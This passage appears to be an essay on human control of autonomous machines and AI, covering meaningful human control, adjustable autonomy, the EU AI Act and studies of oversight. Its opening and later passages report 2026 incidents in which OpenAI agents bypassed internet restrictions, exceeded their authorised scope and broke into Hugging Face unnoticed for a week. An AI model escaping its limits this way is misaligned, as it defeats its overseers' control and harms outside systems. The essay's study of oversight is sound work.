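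On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

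These incidents happened during tests and training, and in several of them the developers had given the agents hacking tasks. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent goes beyond what it is allowed to do. But the supervisors were experts at the companies that had built the agents, and most users are much less able to notice such behaviour. The companies lost control of particular agents but kept overall control, because they could still stop the work.

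### The people behind the machine

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, object to much of how people talk about autonomous machines. They too define autonomy by what a machine decides while running. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because its programmer decided every step in advance. A share-trading program that resolves a tie between two companies by itself is more autonomous than one that asks its user.

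This definition does not imply free will. But the public hears "autonomous" and imagines a machine with its own interests, which may be part of why descriptions of autonomy make people feel threatened. Johnson and Verdicchio also describe "sociotechnical blindness", their term for overlooking the people who decide what to build, when to launch it and how to monitor it.

The Tempe crash supports them. Uber's staff chose the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's braking and removed the second employee. Saying that "a self-driving car killed a pedestrian" leaves out these decisions, and so does blaming only the driver.

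The incidents of 2026 also partly support Johnson and Verdicchio, because people decided to run more than a thousand agents at once, gave them hacking tasks and set up the isolation that failed. However, the two also argue that a machine's unpredictability has limits, and this part of their argument is less convincing now. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't predict its route, but she can see that it has no parts for climbing walls. Similarly, they say, a chess robot could kill the person unplugging it only if somebody had given it the means.

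This reasoning works for machines with narrow abilities. An agent that can write and run programs on a computer connected to the internet can do a huge variety of things with the same few tools, so examining its parts rules out very little. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that a machine could acquire a harmful instruction through learning, but nobody can read through a large learned model to check that it contains none. They also reassure readers that a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racial slurs from Twitter users did not learn to use internet banking. An agent with a browser and its user's password might be able to use internet banking without learning anything new.

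They conclude that the people who release a machine are responsible for what it does. Even if that is right, people can be responsible for a machine without controlling it. OpenAI's staff were responsible for running the test in July, but they didn't direct the attack, and for about a week they didn't know that their agents had carried it out.

### Adjustable autonomy

If too much autonomy weakens supervision and too little wastes people's time, a machine could change its level of autonomy as it works, which researchers call adjustable or variable autonomy. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that a person steers remotely while the connection is good and that acts on its own when the signal drops. The robot can then keep searching for survivors, but it is most autonomous when nobody can supervise it.

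A survey of people's wishes for household robots gives some support to adjusting autonomy by task. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of the same robot to 21 people and asked how much control they would feel they had. The researchers' statistical model gives these scores out of 5:

- a robot that the user steers herself: 3.4
- a robot that acts autonomously after the user has taught it: 2.5
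- a fully autonomous robot that the manufacturer has programmed: 1.5
- a robot that a stranger steers remotely: 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the stranger

The stranger's robot wasn't autonomous, yet it scored well below the autonomous robot that the user had taught. Who decided what the robot did seems to have mattered more to these participants than whether the robot acted by itself.

Participants also wanted different robots for different jobs. For watering plants and fetching the post, most of them favoured one of the two autonomous robots. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they mostly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. When a robot had to feed the dog, some even preferred to have a stranger control it, which one participant compared to hiring a pet sitter.

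The study had a small sample of people under 35, mostly women, who were recruited at an American university and imagined robots they had never used. It compared four fixed designs and didn't test a robot whose autonomy changes. It measured only perceived control, and some participants worried that they would steer the robot badly, so the version they felt most in control of might not have been the safest.

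The hardest part of adjustable autonomy is handing control back to a human. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) reports that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 45 miles per hour travels more than 700 metres in that time. In the Tempe crash, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

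A fast machine needs a fallback that works without a person, because a person may not be able to step in at the moment it fails. Handing back control makes more sense if the machine can detect a difficulty early, such as roadworks two miles ahead, or if it can wait safely. For example, if a delivery robot stops beside a wall, an employee can take five minutes to study the picture from its camera.

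Regularly handing control back to people can also keep them alert. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy later tested a similar idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), and found that people noticed more of the automation's failures after temporarily doing its task themselves. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and operators may welcome it more than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

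Someone also has to decide when the level of autonomy changes. A machine that makes this decision may fail to detect that it needs help. Users may grant more autonomy as they get used to the machine, as the users of Anthropic's agent did. Organisations can also gradually increase autonomy. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which people lose their skills and intervene badly, and the organisation responds by automating more.

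One way to limit this drift is to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue these certificates, and that the developer renew them after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a different environment. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then increase a helper's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. This would measure how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but not whether a tired user would notice that it was doing the wrong work.

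## Meaningful human control and the duty to oversee

Uber's safety driver in Tempe had a brake pedal and was supposed to watch the road, but few people would say this put the car under human control in any useful sense. Critics of autonomous weapons had noticed the same problem years earlier. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack without really deciding anything. The campaign group Article 36 therefore demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and many governments and researchers took up the idea. But the phrase doesn't specify what designers should build or lawmakers should require.

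### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply that detail. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. If a phobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour needs help outside, the process doesn't respond to reasons. If somebody has brainwashed her, the process may respond to reasons, but it isn't her own.

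Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them;
- tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

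The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but it doesn't track the temperature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

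Tracing bases responsibility for an outcome on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. With a machine, somebody else may have made the earlier choice, such as an engineer or the manager who bought it.

### A robot at the care-home door

Suppose a care home puts a robot by its front door at night. The robot can talk to residents, call a nurse and lock the door. Ruth, who is 84 and able to make her own decisions, wants to go out and look at the snow. Arthur has dementia and is heading for the main road in his slippers. The robot should let Ruth out, but delay Arthur and call the nurse. If the building is on fire, it should let both out.

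A robot that locks the door for everyone would keep Arthur safe, but it would fail to track the reasons for letting Ruth leave. A subtler failure would resemble the one with the huskies. If most residents who left safely during training were wearing coats, the robot might learn to open the door for anyone in a coat. It would work well as long as Arthur forgot his coat, but would let him out the first time he wore it.

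The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. Ruth wants to go out, her daughter wants her to stay in, the manager wants no accidents, and the law limits when a care home may lock anyone in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which of these reasons are relevant, and so about whether the robot tracks them. They also accept that people can still do wrong through a system that is under meaningful human control. A manager might knowingly set the robot to lock everyone in so that she can employ fewer nurses. The robot would then respond to her reasons, and investigators could trace Ruth's confinement back to the manager's decision.

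Nobody has to steer the robot for it to meet both conditions. Imagine that the maker has tested it with many kinds of residents, and that the manager has learned what it can't do, accepts responsibility for it and uses it only where it works. She could also change the building. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a city could keep automated cars that handle cyclists badly under control by giving them separate lanes. In the same way, if the door led to an enclosed garden, the robot would rarely need to judge whether a resident was confused. At three in the morning it could then let Ruth out by itself and still be under meaningful human control. (Strictly, the two conditions are necessary ones, so something else might still be missing.)

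Imagine that the engineers know the robot can't recognise confusion, but assume that the staff will make such decisions. The manager accepts that she is responsible, but a sales brochure has convinced her that the robot recognises confusion reliably. The night nurse has a stop button but no training. The engineers understand the robot's limits and the manager accepts responsibility, but nobody does both, so the robot fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between weapons programmers and overconfident commanders. The nurse's button doesn't close the gap, because she can't tell when to press it.

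They conclude that because a user has a duty to check that a system will let her do what she ought to do, its designers have a duty to make that check possible. A care home, for example, can't properly accept responsibility for a robot if it can't find out how the robot responds to people with dementia.

### Can anyone measure it?

Many critics find the idea of meaningful human control too vague. *Who is controlling whom* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) collects complaints that the term is purely political, that it has no substance and that its users have defined it badly. It also cites work by computer scientists who found that, under every definition proposed so far, people could still end up responsible for functions they don't control.

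Tracking is probably the easier condition to test, because its definition suggests an experiment. Staff could act out 20 safe and 20 dangerous attempts to leave the care home. Suppose the robot blocks 18 of the dangerous attempts and 12 of the safe ones.

- Blocked when there is a good reason to block: 18 / 20 = 90%
- Blocked when there is no good reason: 12 / 20 = 60%
- Difference: 30 percentage points

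A maker could truthfully advertise the 90%, but the difference shows that the robot's behaviour depends only weakly on the reasons. A permanently locked door would score 100% on both measures, with a difference of zero. Someone still has to decide how large a difference is enough, and whether trapping Ruth for an hour is as bad as losing Arthur for a minute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

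Tracing is harder to test because it concerns what a person understands. One way is to ask people to predict what the machine will do. Christen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched the start of recorded spacecraft landings in a computer game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right about 68% of the landings by a human expert and 58% of those by an AI system, and they took longer to judge the AI's. When they estimated their own accuracy, they didn't notice that they had done worse with the AI, so an overseer's confidence that she understands a machine is poor evidence that she does.

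Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, tried to turn the theory into a checklist in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022). They ask designers to specify the situations in which a system may morally operate, and to make sure that people and machine work from compatible pictures of the task. The people held responsible should have ability and authority that match their responsibility, and each action of the system should link to a human who knows she is responsible. The night nurse plainly lacks the ability, but an inspector would have to rely on judgment to conclude this, because the checklist includes no numerical test for it.

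The military has a strong interest in better measures of human control. The Dutch research organisation TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a test that measures the degree of human control in a laboratory. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a 2026 NATO report offers a model of how different methods of control interact. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that workable policies need a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. Such a taxonomy seems a sensible place to begin, because a single score would not show whether a commander had lost control through poor training or a broken radio link.

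### Control through accountability

Bryson and Theodorou put much less weight on what happens at the moment of use. They think the technical and legal problems of controlling AI are fairly well understood, but that the political will to hold people accountable is missing. In their view, a company that can't show it took due care when it built a system should be liable for what that system does.

Bryson and Theodorou model the oversight of software on the ordinary company. Organisations manage to get work done even though nobody can read an employee's synapses and some employees are careless or dishonest. They keep accounts, restrict who can open which files and record who agreed to what, while regulators check them from outside. Developers can already record who changed each line of a program and when, but many don't record why, or where their training data came from. Bryson and Theodorou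 answer the objection that nobody could check the work of every programmer in the world by saying that Apple already checks the apps individual programmers submit for the iPhone.

A person has to answer for the machine because the law works mainly by deterring people from doing wrong, and a robot doesn't fear prison, shame or loss as people do. If the law treated a care-home robot as a person who could pay compensation, its makers could use it like a shell company, which separates those who make decisions from those who bear the consequences. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) calls this "responsibility laundering", because people could blame the agent for what they had set it up to do.

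Bryson has since applied the argument to defence in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026), a chapter written for NATO members and partners, partly to persuade them that they can keep such control and partly to explain the different strengths of American and European approaches. Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) summarises the chapter, which also discusses recent apparent failures of control and concludes that humans must make and safeguard the rules. The chapter came out before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week to discover that the agents were its own.

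That incident illustrates the main objection. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", since it seems unfair to blame makers for behaviour they could neither predict nor prevent. The comparison with employees only partly answers this objection. An employer can't predict what her staff will do either, but they have their own reasons to behave well, including the fear of punishment that Bryson and Theodorou say machines lack.

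A due-care standard can also leave victims without compensation. If the maker of the care-home robot tested it thoroughly, kept perfect records and still couldn't have foreseen the trick with the coat, Arthur's family might get nothing. *Vicarious liability* by Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022) considers a different legal tool for such cases, under which employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, likewise lets people claim for harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

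Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of liability require only a causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court could fairly make a robot's maker pay for an accident that nobody foresaw, but it would be harder to justify sending an engineer to prison for it.

Accountability gives makers a strong reason to build machines that people can control, and for some machines it may be the most important cause of that control. But Ruth needs someone to open the door that night so she can get outside, and the prospect of winning a lawsuit won't help her do that.

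### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into duties for high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". In the example, the robot's maker is the provider and the care home is the deployer.

Article 13 concerns what the provider must tell the deployer. The system has to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with clear instructions. These have to cover:

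- who the provider is and how to contact it;
- the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks;
- where relevant, how well it works for particular groups, what input data it needs and what it can do to help explain its output;
- planned changes to the system, and the computing resources and maintenance it needs;
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read its logs.

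If the Act applied to the care-home robot, its maker would have to disclose that the robot can't recognise confusion, provided the maker knew this or could have foreseen the danger. The brochure that misled the manager would not meet this requirement.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 also lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

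| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the night nurse |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the robot can't recognise confusion, and gets an alert if its camera fails. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training and the screen remind her that "confused" is the robot's guess. |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows whether "high risk" means that a resident may fall or may get lost. |
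| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can open the door for Ruth after the robot has locked it. |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | She has a stop button, and pressing it doesn't put anyone in danger. |

If pressing the robot's stop button unlocks the door, Arthur can walk out, but if the door stays locked, Ruth is trapped, possibly in a fire. Guidance from the University of York separates systems that people can turn off without bad consequences from those that must keep operating to remain safe. The robot seems to belong to the second group, so it would need a fallback such as unlocking the door and calling the nurse.

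When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so giving this role to an untrained nurse would break the rule.

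Together, the articles resemble tracing more than tracking. They are meant to ensure that somebody understands the system and has the power to act, but they require the provider only to enable that person to understand and act. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm COBALT explains. The new dates are:

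- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring (the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives this date in its summary);
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The separate transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, with a later deadline for marking the output of some older systems. For example, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That might help Ruth realise she is arguing with a machine, but it wouldn't help her win the argument.

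The Act may not apply to the robot, because guarding a care home's door isn't one of the uses in Annex III. The robot would count as high-risk only on other grounds, for instance as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Providers can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomes the requirement that such providers still register in a public database, but objects that they now have to publish less information there. EDRi expects this to make it harder for human rights groups to track which systems are in use.

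### Rules for machines, and a standard for controllability

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more concrete. It covers machines whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", which mostly means machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. The software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. If a learned component performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

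Where relevant, the regulation requires machines that work with people to communicate what they plan to do and why, in a way their operators can follow. It also calls for designers to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine can cause, which is unusual in a law about machinery.

For mobile machines that drive themselves, the regulation requires a supervisory function. It must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and alert her to present or approaching danger. She may use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. This is stricter than anything in Article 14, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will pay attention, just as the active camera in Tempe didn't guarantee it.

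Legislators have tried to reduce the overlap between the two laws. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the provisional deal on the Digital Omnibus moved AI-enabled machinery to a different section of Annex I. Products in that section mainly follow their own sector's rules and don't have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For a robot that counts as machinery, the supervisory function may then matter more in practice than the five abilities in Article 14.

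ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, gives engineers more detail. It defines controllability as a property that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning. Designers who follow this voluntary specification have to consider whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes to the controller and back, what resources the transfer takes, and what happens if the situation is uncertain during the transfer. They then test whether all this works. The specification allows the controller to be another machine, so a system can be controllable in this sense without a human controlling it.

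### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. A group of government experts in Geneva has until the end of 2026 to agree on possible elements of one. It works from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair keeps revising. According to Bode (2026), paragraph 20 of this year's text lists specific measures to implement human judgement and control and to promote human responsibility. Earlier drafts also referred to judgement and control that suit the context. The United States has long objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" and prefers to speak of appropriate human judgement. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block the result.

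Much of the disagreement is about timing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one camp, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, that wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The lawyer Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by planning carefully and deploying a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that commanders don't have to exercise control at the last moment. But they doubt that present procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its legal limits, the risk of hacking and her staff's training on top of her existing work.

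Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, go further and call the usual insistence on a final human veto "wrong". They argue that asking an officer to approve a strike comes far too late in the process. This is plausible, since software may already have chosen which targets she sees and how urgent they look. Still, her veto could save a school that the planners had overlooked, and earlier human choices are hardly a reason to remove it.

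### Does required oversight work?

The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on abilities that, according to the evidence, people mostly lack, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to its human reviewer, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Christen and colleagues similarly warn that overseers may become "moral scapegoats". Harvard's JOLT Digest describes human review in high-pressure settings as "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system".

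Three experiments published in 2025 tested people in roughly the position the law gives to overseers. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* reports that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness. They also discussed how little guidance they had about when to override the advice.

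In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with and without a simulated AI system. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The AI's recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

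Training may not stop people from being misled by faulty AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no errors. The sample was small and the study involved no real patients, but the doctors knew the subject and had the kind of training that lawmakers tend to recommend.

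None of the experiments reproduced everything the AI Act requires. The participants didn't have a provider's full account of the system's weaknesses, for example, and a discriminatory system might fail other parts of the law before it reached an overseer. But the experiments do show that an alert, competent person with full power to reject an AI system's advice often won't reject it when she should.

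### What could replace a nominal overseer

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and he wants the public to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't propose removing people, but this would shift the burden from the night nurse to the people who bought the robot. Johan Laux, who leads a project on the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), makes a similar argument in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Democracies limit officials' powers and have others check their work because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux thinks lawmakers should treat the people who oversee AI with the same suspicion.

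The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends keeping human overseers, but with rules that require them to show they can override the system. Workers should also regularly practise without it, as pilots do. The care home could run an inexpensive monthly test in which a colleague pretends to be a resident whom the robot has wrongly locked in. The manager could record whether the nurse notices and how long she takes to open the door. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

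Such tests may show that no available person can do the job, in which case the manager could choose the enclosed garden, a simpler alarm or another nurse. The Italian and German results also suggest that repairing the system can achieve more than supervising it. Participants' choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair AI, although their own prejudices still affected those choices.

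Christen and colleagues suggest reversing the roles of the human and the AI. They imagine a terrorist's drone flying towards a stadium, which defenders can bring down only where the wreck will hurt somebody. In the usual arrangement, an AI system picks a park because few people are there, and a hurried supervisor approves without noticing that a kindergarten is having its garden party. In the reversed arrangement, the operator looks at the options and decides first, and the AI steps in if she seems stressed or about to make a mistake, though she can still make the final decision.

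This makes her decision more clearly her own, and she doesn't have to find errors in reasoning she can't follow. But the AI would sometimes object to good decisions too. An operator who had rightly avoided the park might change her mind when the AI recommended it, and the children would then be no safer than before.

### Is complete control always good?

All these proposals assume that more control over machines is desirable. Nyholm questions this for robots that look and behave like people. He begins with the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in 2021 as a friendly humanoid that people could easily outrun and overpower. The design had no face or personality, so it was easy to regard as a tool. He then asks readers to imagine the same total control over something like Erica, a robot that closely resembles a living woman.

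Nyholm's argument depends on what is being controlled. People admire self-control, and many philosophers consider it good in itself. Control over another adult is usually wrong in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he isn't worried about harming them. But he thinks a very humanlike robot can still represent a person, so wanting complete control over it can represent something ugly. He calls this the "new control problem". It leads to a dilemma, because giving up control over such a robot may be dangerous and keeping it may be objectionable.

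Nyholm prefers to avoid building humanlike robots without a very strong reason. If people do build them, he suggests controlling them in a way that acknowledges how distasteful it would be to treat a human like that. He sees no such difficulty with AI systems that work as extensions of their users. When a hospital controls its diagnostic software, it is arguably controlling its own conduct, and this self-control may even be a virtue.

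One of two objections in a published reply is that nobody wants complete control. Even a jealous husband doesn't want to decide how often his wife blinks, and a robot would be useless if its owner had to decide every movement. People do want considerable control, though, and the reply accepts that this is enough to raise Nyholm's problem.

The other objection is more serious, because it denies that control over people is generally wrong. Parents control small children, which Nyholm himself accepts in a later paper. Employers direct their staff, teachers stop pupils from smoking in class, and the head of a research project makes sure the work gets done. Such control is often part of doing a job well, as long as it stays within the role. A manager may correct an employee's work but may not interfere with the employee's religion. By analogy, the owner of a humanlike robot made for emotional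 support could rightly check that it is safe and helps her, while forcing it to utter slurs or destroy itself might still be objectionable.

The reply leaves open whether controlling a humanlike robot is more like managing an employee than like bullying a partner. Unlike a robot, an employee can resign. But the comparison suggests that the symbolism depends on what the controller does. If the care home's robot had a human face, a nurse who stopped it from locking Ruth in would look like a colleague correcting a mistake, and few people watching would think of slavery.
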